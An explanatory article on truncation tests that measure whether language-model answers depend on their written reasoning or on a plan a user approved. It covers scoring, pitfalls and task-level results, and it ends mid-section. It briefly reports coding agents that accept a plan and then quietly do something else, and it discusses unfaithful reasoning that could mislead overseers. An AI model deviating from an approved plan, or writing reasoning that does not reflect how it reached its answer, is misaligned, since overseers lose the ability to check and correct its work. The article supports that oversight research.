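# Truncating an approved plan to test whether language-model answers depend on it

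## What does it mean for an answer to depend on a plan?

A truncation test measures how much a language model relies on a written plan, or on its own written reasoning, when it produces an answer. The experimenter cuts the text short, makes the model answer from what remains, and compares that answer with the one the model gave when it had the full text. If the two nearly always match, the deleted part probably had little effect on the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test for the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer a question. The test is also relevant now that people approve plans that AI systems propose and then leave those systems to do the work, with no easy way to tell whether the plan influenced the result.

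### Approving a plan

Programming tools are an everyday example. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. Its documentation, *Permission modes*, describes a "plan mode" in which the model explores the code and writes a plan. In ordinary sessions, the model cannot edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can rewrite the plan in a text editor, send it back for more work, or accept it.

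When users accept the plan, they also choose how closely the work that follows is supervised. They can review every edit or switch to an automatic mode in which a second model screens the agent's actions. The second model blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to come from hostile text, which is different from checking that the work follows the plan.

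Developers treat this stage as a form of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists "co-planning" among four kinds of oversight work that developers do with coding agents. In co-planning, the developer and the agent agree on the requirements before the work starts, partly to make later checking easier.

An approved plan is a list of steps or subquestions that a person or an overseeing system accepts before a model carries it out. The executor is the model that receives the plan and produces the answer or the actions. The planner and the executor may be the same model or two different models.

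Users complain that executors depart from the plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and extracted 6,623 reports of failure. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent had departed from the expected course, for instance from a plan it had already agreed with the user. In the paper's paraphrase, one user approves the plan and "then it quietly does something else". These figures count complaints, so they don't measure how often the failure happens. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and the failures those users had met most often bore no relation to those reported most often on Reddit.

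### Why a reward for results leaves the plan optional

Some of these departures from the plan may have ordinary causes. In a long job, error messages and file contents pile up after the plan, and the model may give the plan less weight. Training can also lead a model away from its plan. Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the final result, models are rewarded for correct outputs "regardless of how they arrive at them" (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*).

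In *WebAnchor*, for example, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained web-research agents in two stages. In the first, the model wrote an opening plan, and another language model scored it against rubrics for qualities such as how well it broke up the task. In the second, the model that wrote the plan carried out the task. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer exactly matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, with no reward for intermediate steps. This is the approved-plan setting, except that a rubric replaces the human approver. Yu and colleagues describe the second stage as aligning execution with the plan, but the reward formula includes only the answer and the reference, not the plan.

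Suppose one executor follows the plan faithfully and another ignores it and answers from the question alone. When both answer correctly, they earn the same reward, so training on those questions doesn't favor the first. When the plan helps, the reward favors following it. Yu and colleagues found that a wrong first step cut accuracy by between 23.6% and 30.9%, depending on the benchmark. But when the executor does better working its own way, the same reward pushes it away from the plan.

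*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent on real software bugs. The agent's standard plan has four phases: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. Nothing enforces the plan, which Liu and colleagues call "advisory". Removing it lowered the success rate of all four models they tried. Yet, excluding results that varied from run to run, each model also fixed between 4 and 16 bugs without the plan that it had failed to fix with it. With the plan, the models had written faulty reproduction tests and got stuck trying to satisfy them. Without it, they skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, though possibly from memory of the published solution. The study did not train the models on these outcomes, but doing so would have rewarded them, on those bugs, for skipping a step that a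 careful reviewer might well have insisted on.

The alternative is to reward the steps. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that this encourages a model to follow "a human-approved process", while rewarding outcomes may reinforce a process nobody would approve. A year earlier, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* had compared the two approaches on a set of mathematics problems. Supervising only the results gave about the same rate of wrong final answers as supervising the steps, with less labelling. But correct reasoning steps required feedback on the steps, a difference that the final answers alone would not have shown.

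### Why a consistent answer proves little

An executor's answer may not depend on the approved plan even when it is just what the plan would lead one to expect. A capable executor given a poor plan can fall back on its own planning and still succeed. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) gives this as a reason not to reward a planner based on one executor's success rate. The paper instead runs a strong executor and a weak one, each with and without the plan, and rewards the planner for how much the plan improves performance.

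Observing an executor's steps gives more information than observing only its results. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own declared plans as context, then used a rule-based check to see whether the agents took every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. Between 12% and 68% of runs passed, depending on the model and benchmark, and runs with long plans generally passed less often than those with short ones. This kind of check detects when an executor doesn't follow its plan.

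A compliance check is much less informative about an executor that passes than about one that fails. Liu and colleagues found that agents with no plan still went through much of the standard sequence, which they had presumably learned in training. Such an agent would score well against a plan it had never seen. DeepSeek-R1, one of the four models in that study, complied with the standard plan less than the others did, yet its success rate fell substantially when the plan was removed, so it seems to have used the plan without following it closely.

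An answer depends on a plan to the extent that changing or removing the plan's text changes the answer. Resemblance between the plan and the model's behaviour cannot establish this, because dependence is causal.

### Reasoning traces and faithfulness

Most research on dependence concerns reasoning traces rather than plans. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Lanham and colleagues warn that although the trace comes before the answer, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one." The answer may already have been determined when the model read the question. They call reasoning post-hoc when the model produces it after the conclusion is settled.

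The broader term is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In one worrying example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with no explanation at all.

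Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. The same applies to approved plans, so a reader's approval measures plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any readable account of a large model's computation leaves something out. Dependence is a narrower notion than faithfulness, and a text can influence an answer without truthfully describing how the model reached it.

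Overseers care whether answers depend on plans because they would like to supervise models by reading their stated reasoning. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) explains that people find it harder to verify a model's output as tasks get harder, and that the process behind an output is often easier to evaluate than the output itself. A manager who cannot tell whether a large code change is correct may still be able to tell whether the approach is sensible. A reader might also catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. Neither check works if the model's behaviour does not depend on the reasoning it writes down.

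Korbak and colleagues offer a reason for some optimism about traces. Current language models can do only a limited amount of serial computation before they write the next piece of text, so on a hard enough task they have to write down intermediate results and read them back, using the trace as working memory. That argument doesn't carry over easily to an approved plan, which someone fixed before the work began and which may contain no intermediate results.

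### Changing the text and watching the answer

If reading and watching cannot settle whether a text matters, an experimenter can intervene by changing the text while holding the question fixed. In the notation above, the experimenter compares *f*(*q*, *p*) with *f*(*q*, *p*′), where *p*′ is the altered text. In a truncation test, *p*′ is the first part of *p*. Other interventions insert a mistake or reword a passage. Because only the text has changed, a different answer is evidence that the text affects the answer, provided that the executor's ordinary randomness would not have produced the difference.

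In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot arm's movements depended on a plan. A planner chose waypoints, each consisting of a target position, a gripper setting and a duration, and an executor turned them into motion. The executor also received the camera images and the instruction, and the researchers note that ordinary training does not force it to base its actions on the plan. They replaced each target position with the arm's position at that moment and left everything else unchanged. On a set of long simulated tasks, where the system succeeded more than 90% of the time, the success rate did not fall. The executor did respond to the durations, so it used that part of the plan but did not use the targets. After the team redesigned the connection between planner and executor, the same replacement lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points.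 This executor had learned from demonstrations and not from rewards, which suggests that the problem extends beyond reinforcement learning.

### What a cut removes: The Shins and Paramore

Radhakrishnan and colleagues give a simple example for language models. The model is asked a yes-or-no question, whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. It splits this into two subquestions about when each band formed, answers them with 1996 and 2004, and then chooses yes. In one of their methods, the model writes all of this in a single text. In another, it answers each subquestion in a separate context that doesn't include the original question, and a final step combines the results. In both methods, the model's context includes the original question, the subquestions and the subanswers when it gives its final answer.

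We can now cut the text after the first subanswer and require the executor to answer at once, with no further reasoning, a procedure known as early answering. The executor still has the year 1996 and the question, which names both bands, but it no longer has the year 2004. If it now switches its answer to no, the deleted text was affecting the answer.

If the answer is still yes, there are several possible explanations. The model may have learned in training when Paramore formed, in which case it didn't need the second subanswer. It may have learned both dates and would have answered yes without any of the text, which would make its reasoning post-hoc. It may have answered yes because 1996 seemed early enough. Or it may have guessed, and with two choices a guess matches the original answer about half the time. A single question cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers cut the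 text at several points, including before the first word, and repeat the test over many questions.

A bare plan for the same question, unlike a text with results in it, would only list steps: find out when The Shins formed, find out when Paramore formed, and compare the dates. Cutting it after the first step removes no facts, because it contained none. The executor loses only two instructions, which the question practically implies. If it must answer at once, it has to recall both dates from memory, as it would with the whole plan. If it may work before answering, it will most likely reconstruct the missing steps and look up or recall the second date anyway.

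An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the executor ignored the text when the text is a plan than when it is a trace. An executor that would have followed every step of the full plan could still give the same answer after the plan is cut. The exception is a step that settles something the question leaves open. If the plan had specified that a band counts as formed only when it releases its first record, deleting that line could change the answer, because the executor could not recover the definition from what it knows about The Shins.

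## How is a truncation test run and scored?

Lanham and colleagues ran the test on a 175-billion-parameter model, using the reasoning traces it wrote for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one algebra question, 30% of an imaginary people, the Huhulians, own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model must work out what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. The options are (A) 0.084%, (B) 24%, (C) 4.67%, (D) 7.2% and (E) 15.6%.

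### One question, five answers

The model first thinks step by step, and the experimenter saves the trace. On this question it wrote four sentences. The first two restate the percentages from the question, the third multiplies them to get 7.2%, and the last gives the answer as (D). A new user message then asks for the "single, most likely answer", and the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply, up to the bracket before the letter, so the model only has to supply the letter. It answers (D). This is the full-text answer, and the experimenter compares all the others with it.

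Next, a program splits the trace into sentences. The experimenter builds prefixes from them, starting with an empty text and adding one sentence at a time until the trace is complete. Each prefix replaces the original trace in the conversation, and the experimenter asks for the answer with the same closing message. The model adds no reasoning of its own. A four-sentence trace therefore yields five answers.

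With the empty prefix, the model has only the question, which is the no-text baseline. The first two sentences add almost nothing because they repeat the question. The third gives the number 7.2%, which the model only has to match to an option, and the last gives that option's letter.

A truncated-text answer counts as a match if it is the same as the full-text answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose the trace had contained an error and the model had answered (C) instead of the correct (D). An early (C) would then match, and an early (D) would not. The test is meant to detect whether the text changed the answer, and a text can do that by leading the model to a wrong answer.

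Some later studies score accuracy instead. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), for example, measures it at every 20% of the trace. Accuracy reflects the model's ability as well as its dependence on the text. A model that gets half the questions right whatever text it sees would stay 50 points below a perfect score at every truncation point, even though its answers don't depend on the text.

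Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 traces for each problem because a single trace is only one of many the model might have written. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

### The curve and the area over it

The share of matching answers, plotted against the fraction of text kept, is the truncation curve. If *m*(*x*) is the share that match when the model sees a fraction *x* of the text, the area over the curve is

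AOC = 1 − ∫ *m*(*x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 to 1.

Experimenters measure *m* at only a few points, so they join the points with straight lines and add up the areas underneath, a method called the trapezoid rule. The table gives two invented curves for texts of four steps.

| Text kept | Gradual curve | Late curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 61.4% |
| 25% | 45% | 61.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 61.4% |
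| 75% | 90% | 61.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AOC | 0.34 | 0.34 |

On the gradual curve, the average heights of the four segments are 42.5%, 52.5%, 75% and 95%. Each segment covers a quarter of the text, so the area under the curve is the mean of those numbers, 66.25%, and the AOC is 0.3375. The late curve has almost the same AOC, even though each step on the gradual curve brings the model closer to its final answer and only the last step on the late curve does. The curve is therefore needed as well as the area to see which steps matter.

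The highest possible AOC also depends on the number of steps. Even if no answer matches until the whole text is in place, there is some area under the straight line to the final point, which limits the AOC to 0.875 for a four-step text and 0.5 for a one-step text. Guessing lowers the limit further. If the model chooses evenly among the options whenever the text is cut, the limit for a four-step text is about 0.70 with five options and 0.44 with two. Models also favor certain answer letters, which requires a separate correction. A lower AOC on yes-or-no questions than on five-option questions may therefore have nothing to do with how the model uses its reasoning.

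Researchers also combine traces in different ways. Lanham and colleagues computed an AOC for each length of trace and averaged them, weighting each length by how common it was. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged traces of all lengths into one curve and reported the area on a scale of 0 to 100. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a way of making reasoning more faithful, defines the area separately for each question. These areas are comparable only within a study or between studies that made the same choices.

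### Probabilities instead of answers

Counting matches discards information when a cut makes the model less sure of its answer without changing it. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, scored truncated traces by the probability of the full-text answer instead. For a question *q*, a trace *r* and the answer *a* that the model gave after the whole trace, the score is

*s* = log *p*(*a* | *q*, *r*) − log *p*(*a* | *q*, prefix of *r*).

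Suppose the model gives (D) a probability of 0.98 after the full trace and 0.55 after two sentences. It chooses (D) both times, so the matching test records no change, but *s* is 0.58, which means that the cut divided the answer's probability by about 1.8. A score of zero means that the cut did not change the probability, and a negative score means that the cut raised it.

Swaroop and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, only on final answers. It then averaged 3.95 on a set of school mathematics problems and 0.21 on yes-or-no general knowledge questions. A cut typically made the answer about 50 times less likely on the mathematics problems and about 1.2 times less likely on the general knowledge questions.

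Logarithms can also exaggerate differences between very small probabilities. A fall from 0.98 to 0.001 and a fall from 0.98 to 0.00001 both leave the model very unlikely to give the answer, but their scores differ by 4.6, so a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Reporting both measures makes sense where the model's probabilities are available. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) computes the probability of every answer letter after a cut, and these probabilities can be used to calculate either measure and to track the model's confidence through a trace.

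### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

After a cut, the experimenter can make the model answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues did, to measure what it can conclude from the text so far. The experimenter can also let the model go on reasoning and measure the answer it eventually reaches, but the model can then replace what the experimenter deleted.

Forcing an answer immediately can give very different results from letting the model continue. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems. At 90 points where the model already had the correct answer, they inserted a remark into its trace that claimed an earlier error and proposed a wrong answer. When they forced an answer straight afterwards, only 32.2% of answers were correct, and 64.4% repeated the planted one. When they let the model continue,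 93.6% of its final answers were correct, compared with 94.4% from the same points without the remark. Although they added text rather than removing it, the lesson also applies to cuts. A passage can strongly affect the model's immediate answer and have almost no effect on its final one.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) applies both procedures to the same 20 reasoning traces, in which a 14-billion-parameter model worked on ten hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. After each sentence, the researchers made the model answer immediately, 100 times, and measured how much that sentence changed the distribution of answers. They also had the model write the rest of the trace 100 times starting just after the sentence and 100 times starting just before it. From the second set, they counted only the runs in which the replacement sentence differed in meaning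 from the original.

Calculations mattered most under forced answering, while sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about the work so far mattered most when the model continued. Bogdan and colleagues explain that earlier sentences may already have determined a calculation, in which case the model will redo it if it is deleted. A planning sentence contains no number that would help a model forced to answer immediately, but it influences which calculations come next. The sample was only ten problems, chosen from those the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, but the result is a reason to expect forced answering to underrate plans.

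Letting the model continue reasoning after each cut takes much more compute, since it must write new reasoning instead of a few words. It also changes what a match means, because a model that reaches its original answer from an empty prefix has written a whole new trace and may have relied on every line of it.

### Where the text is cut

Lanham and colleagues cut the text after each sentence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used lists of subquestions with answers, and treated each question and its answer as one step. Researchers often cut long traces at fixed intervals; Zhou and colleagues cut every 512 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Bogdan and colleagues preferred sentences to paragraphs because a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps.

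Cutting at shorter intervals reveals more changes in the answer. When Zhou and colleagues checked a set of 240 traces every 1,024 or 512 tokens, they found five that had reached a correct answer early and later lost it. When they checked every 256 tokens, they found seven. The score also depends on whether length is measured in sentences or words. The closing sentence of the Huhulian trace is a quarter of its sentences but only about a seventh of its words. If the curves in the table were plotted against words, the late curve would have an AOC of about 0.36, and the gradual curve's AOC would hardly change.

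Some researchers omit the empty prefix. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (2026), for example, starts its curves at 10% of the text. A score can be high at that point because the model could already produce the answer without the text or because the first tenth was enough to produce it, and only a test with the empty prefix can distinguish the two.

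### When the text states the answer

Lanham and colleagues note that their model's answer almost always appeared in the last steps of the trace. The model can copy it from there when the closing message prompts for an answer, so the final rise in a truncation curve may show only this copying.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much a final line stating the answer can distort a related test, which replaces steps with errors instead of deleting them. The test used worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each ending with such a line. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed just the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

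In another experiment, the model was right 95% of the time when wrong reasoning ended with the correct answer, but only 40% of the time when correct reasoning ended with a wrong one. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, almost never followed a wrong answer line, so the problem may be smaller in today's leading models. Experimenters can avoid the problem by removing the answer line before building the prefixes, or by plotting the curve with and without that line.

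Models also sometimes write down the answer early, then spend many more lines checking it or trying other approaches. To account for this, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) records how often the correct answer already appears in the kept text. When it does, the model's answer can match after an early cut even if the model relied completely on the kept text.

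### The words that force an answer, and unfinished text

Current reasoning models write their traces in a marked-off block. To force an answer, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) adds the marker that closes the block, followed by the opening words of an answer. Bogdan and colleagues used a phrase beginning "Therefore, the final answer is". Added phrases like these can themselves influence the answer.

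Zhou and colleagues checked this on cut traces where the model also answered without the added phrase. The answers with and without the phrase were either both correct or both incorrect 85.7% of the time. The researchers conclude that the wording matters little, but disagreement in one case out of seven is not negligible when a ten-point difference may decide how the test is interpreted.

Garcia found a more extreme case, in which a 7-billion-parameter model put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers when a sentence promising to verify the computation replaced the answer line. A blander sentence removed most of the problem. An experimenter can guard against such effects by using the same closing words after every prefix, including the full text, and by repeating a sample of the tests with different closing words.

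Editing a step is the main alternative to truncation. Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. Swaroop and colleagues replaced a step with an irrelevant fact, and either kept the later steps or had the model write new ones. If the later steps are kept, they may still contain the result and hide the effect of the edit. If the model rewrites them, it may correct the error. Edits also add foreign text to the trace, and the model may respond to how unusual that text is as well as to its content. Truncation adds no text, but it leaves the reasoning unfinished, which can also disrupt the model. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), the model had to follow a fixed series of steps, and cutting the reasoning after step two lowered its accuracy from 78.1% to 32.6%. That was below the 44.7% it averaged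 with no documents or reasoning, so much of the drop probably came from the broken format.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried to measure this disruption with a model that reads a group conversation and decides whether to speak. Cutting its reasoning trace in half changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. They infer that much of the raw rate of change reflects disruption of the format. But the filler also removed the first half of the reasoning, which the truncated version kept, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of losing content from the effect of disrupting the format.

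They also observed that nearly all the changes went from silence to speaking, and that without any reasoning the model chose to speak almost every time. A cut may therefore push a model toward its default action. An overall rate of change doesn't show this, so experimenters who test actions should report the rate separately for each original decision.

### Rerunning the full text

A model may give different answers to the same prompt, and a truncation test will count the difference as dependence unless the experimenter allows for it. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token, does not fully solve the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the last digits. The order can depend on which other requests the machine is processing, and a tiny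 difference can decide between two tokens that are almost equally probable.

In a long trace, one changed token can alter much of what follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The standard deviation of its accuracy on a mathematics competition was up to 9% in a common 16-bit number format, but its accuracy hardly varied in a 32-bit format.

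The remedy is to rerun the full text under the same conditions and count how often the answer matches. If reruns of the full text behind the gradual curve match 94% of the time, the 90% agreement with three quarters of the text is 4 points below the full-text rate, rather than 10 points below perfect agreement. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows why this matters in a different kind of test, where changing the order of multiple-choice options altered one commercial model's answers about as often as repeating the question with the options in the same order.

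The full-text answer must also come from the same closing message as the other answers. *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits* notes that a newly forced answer can differ from the one in the original response even when the model sees 100% of the text. The noise is greater if the model continues reasoning after each cut, because an empty prefix leads to a completely new trace. The natural baseline in that case is how often two independently written traces reach the same answer, which Lanham and colleagues plotted for their test of reworded reasoning.

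### Running the test on a bare plan

Making the executor answer immediately after reading a bare plan, such as the three steps for the question about The Shins and Paramore, would mostly test its memory. The executor therefore has to work out the answer after every cut, so each run is a case of continued reasoning.

The experimenter splits the approved plan at its listed steps and gives each prefix to the executor in a new session, with the same question, tools and limits. The executor finishes the task, and the experimenter compares the result with the one from the full plan. Each run needs a new session because an executor that helped write the plan may still have the deleted steps in its conversation history. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the plan periodically made coding agents less likely to violate it, so any reminder sent during a truncation test must contain only the shortened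 plan.

A shortened plan can also look complete. An executor told only to find out when The Shins formed might do that and stop, or it might continue until it had answered the question. The experimenter must decide whether to present the prefix as the whole plan or only its beginning, and the second choice encourages the executor to fill in the rest. Liu and colleagues found that a poor plan hurt performance more than no plan, so performance may fall before it rises as more of the plan is included.

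Matching is also harder to define, because two runs of the same executor can fix the same bug with different code. The experimenter needs a rule, such as counting two versions as a match if they pass the same tests, and should apply it to several runs with the full plan to measure how often they match each other.

Another way to score the test is to examine the executor's actions. Oota and colleagues instructed an evaluator to break a plan into separate units of work and check the record of the run for evidence that the agent completed each one. The evaluator must not assume that a step took place just because the task succeeded. If the agent openly revises its plan, the evaluator judges it by the new version.

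Comparing how often the executor carries out a step when the plan includes it and when it has been deleted can reveal dependence that isn't visible in the final result. Suppose a coding plan includes a step to write a test that reproduces the bug. If the executor writes the test in 90% of runs whether or not the plan mentions it, the step has little influence. If the rate falls to 20% when the step is missing, the executor was writing the test because of the plan, even if the finished code is the same.

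## How much does dependence vary between tasks?

How much a model depends on its reasoning trace varies widely between tasks. Lanham and colleagues found that the trace changed their model's answer from the one it gave without a trace more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The comparison dates from 2023 and used a much weaker model and much shorter traces than today's, so it serves here as a historical baseline.

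The researchers picked eight multiple-choice tasks where they expected written reasoning to help. A higher AOC means more dependence on the trace.

| Task | What the questions test | AOC | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a Chinese civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
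| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | How a passage continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Facts that people often get wrong | 0.11 | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | Easier school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

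On AQuA, few early answers matched the full-text answer until the last two sentences were included. Some of the late rise in matches may come from the model copying an answer stated at the end.

Inserting a mistake into the trace instead of cutting it gave the same ranking, except that HellaSwag moved above MMLU. The AOC was higher on every task, ranging from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of leaving the text unfinished.

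*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar order with a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had faithfulness scores of 0.61 on AQuA, 0.41 on LogiQA and 0.23 on TruthfulQA. How much scores vary depends on which tasks a study includes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that sensitivity to truncation was fairly similar across their tasks and lowest on OpenBookQA. Without AQuA and LogiQA, the highest AOC in the table above would be 0.12.

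### Why accuracy gains are a poor guide

Lanham and colleagues were surprised to find little sign that models depend most on their traces where the traces help most. Reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA by about one point, but the task ranked second in dependence. Reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by nearly five points, yet its AOC was higher than those of four tasks where accuracy rose (though only just higher than TruthfulQA's). The correlation between AOC and accuracy gain is 0.72 across all eight tasks, but −0.10 when AQuA is excluded.

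Answers can depend heavily on reasoning even when it improves accuracy only slightly, because accuracy reflects only the net effect of changed answers. If reasoning corrects 12 answers in every hundred and spoils 11, accuracy rises by one point, as on LogiQA, even though 23 answers have changed. Any switches from one wrong option to another add to that count without affecting accuracy. A large gain does guarantee that at least some answers depend on the reasoning.

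The gain also depends on how good the reasoning is. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested models on analytical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. A 32-billion-parameter model without special training in reasoning scored 34% without a trace and 36% with one. A model of the same size that had learned to reason at length scored 32% without a trace and 89% with one. The two scored about the same without a trace, so the difference came from the reasoning they wrote. The 2023 model's reasoning on LogiQA may likewise have been good enough to change its answers but not to improve them.

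This matters because accuracy gains are much easier to find in the literature than truncation curves. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) evaluated 14 models on 20 datasets and found that reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, it made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Models can still depend on their traces in tasks where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, as on HellaSwag, where the trace changed answers for the worse.

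But high accuracy does limit dependence. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without the trace. The two answers can differ only if at least one is wrong, so they could have differed on at most 8% of questions. A low AOC was therefore almost inevitable, and it gives little indication of how the model uses its traces on questions that are hard for it. The limit doesn't fully explain the result on OpenBookQA, where by the same calculation up to 34% of answers could have changed, but fewer than 10% did.

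### Limited ability or visible logic?

Lanham and colleagues suggest two reasons why AQuA and LogiQA stood out. The model may rely on its trace because it has limited ability to do these tasks without one. Alternatively, because both tasks involve logical reasoning, it may be clearer that the final answer should follow from the text.

The results in the table fit the limited-ability explanation well. Without a trace, the model got 28% of AQuA questions right, not far above the 20% it would get by guessing among five options. AOC falls as unaided accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.94. Leaving out both AQuA and LogiQA barely changes this (−0.93), so the pattern does not depend on the two logical tasks. However, the correlation comes from only eight data points, and part of it is built in because high unaided accuracy limits how much the answers can depend on the trace.

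TruthfulQA is the main exception. The model did worse on it unaided than on MMLU or HellaSwag, yet depended on its trace slightly less. TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions, so the model may often have settled on a wrong answer before it began reasoning and then kept it.

Visible logic explains why AQuA and LogiQA show the most dependence, but not why AQuA shows so much more than LogiQA or why the other six tasks rank as they do. Lanham and colleagues also had doubts about this explanation, because dependence varied with model size on the same tasks and rose with difficulty on addition problems.

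Even so, their design cannot fully separate the explanations. The two logical tasks were also the hardest for the model, and the tasks differed in subject matter, number of options and trace length. The number of options and trace length can explain only a little of the spread. Guessing limits the AOC of a four-sentence trace to about 0.70 with five options and 0.66 with four. Ignoring guessing, going from three sentences to six raises the highest possible AOC from 0.83 to 0.92. The gap between AQuA (0.44) and MMLU (0.12) is much larger than either of these differences. Separating difficulty from subject matter requires a different kind of experiment.

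### The same questions in eight languages

One approach is to ask the same questions in languages the model knows less well. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this with four small open models and MMLU questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. Half the subjects, such as world religions, mainly tested knowledge, and half, such as formal logic, tested reasoning.

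The researchers had another model change one word of each trace to its opposite, then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. On knowledge questions, the probability fell by more than about 1% for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. On reasoning questions, the average effect was about the same in languages with little training text as in those with a lot. We would expect this pattern from limited ability if the models could recall many of the facts in English but not in Yoruba, and had to work through the mathematics in every language.

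Resck and colleagues' evidence for the limited-ability explanation comes from inserting mistakes, not from truncation. When they kept only the first third of each trace, dependence did not rise significantly for knowledge questions in languages with less training text. For reasoning questions it fell, and differences in trace length did not explain why. The fall was no longer significant after they dropped two models that produced few usable answers in Yoruba. Only 35% of all Yoruba attempts gave a usable trace and answer, so those attempts may be unrepresentative.

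### Difficulty within a single subject

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted an error in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and kept only questions it had originally answered correctly. MMLU is useful for comparing subjects because every question has four options, and they planted the same kinds of error in all 29 subjects they tested. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". Resck and colleagues class global facts as a knowledge subject, so visible logic probably isn't why the model followed the text there. A single AOC for all of MMLU would hide this variation.

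Results on arithmetic are also evidence against the idea that dependence is determined by how visibly the answer follows from the working. Altering a number or an operation in the trace led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and in 64.5% on a harder set of multistep calculations, although the answer follows just as visibly in both.

Jia and Mu conclude that the trace matters more as a task gets harder for the model being tested. In a statistical analysis of 28,584 continuations, they attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. But their four levels of difficulty were different datasets or parts of datasets, so the 98.8% includes the effects of any other differences between them. They acknowledge that the comparison within MMLU is better evidence.

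They also measured difficulty by accuracy with a trace, but the limited-ability explanation is about what a model can do without one. A model that solves school problems easily in writing may be unable to solve them in a single step. Swaroop and colleagues forced a small model to answer such problems immediately, and its answers were very sensitive to cuts. Planted errors had little effect on Gemma's GSM8K answers, probably because the model could redo the working afterwards. School mathematics can therefore rank low for dependence when the model can continue working and high when it must answer at once.

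### When the written steps are indispensable

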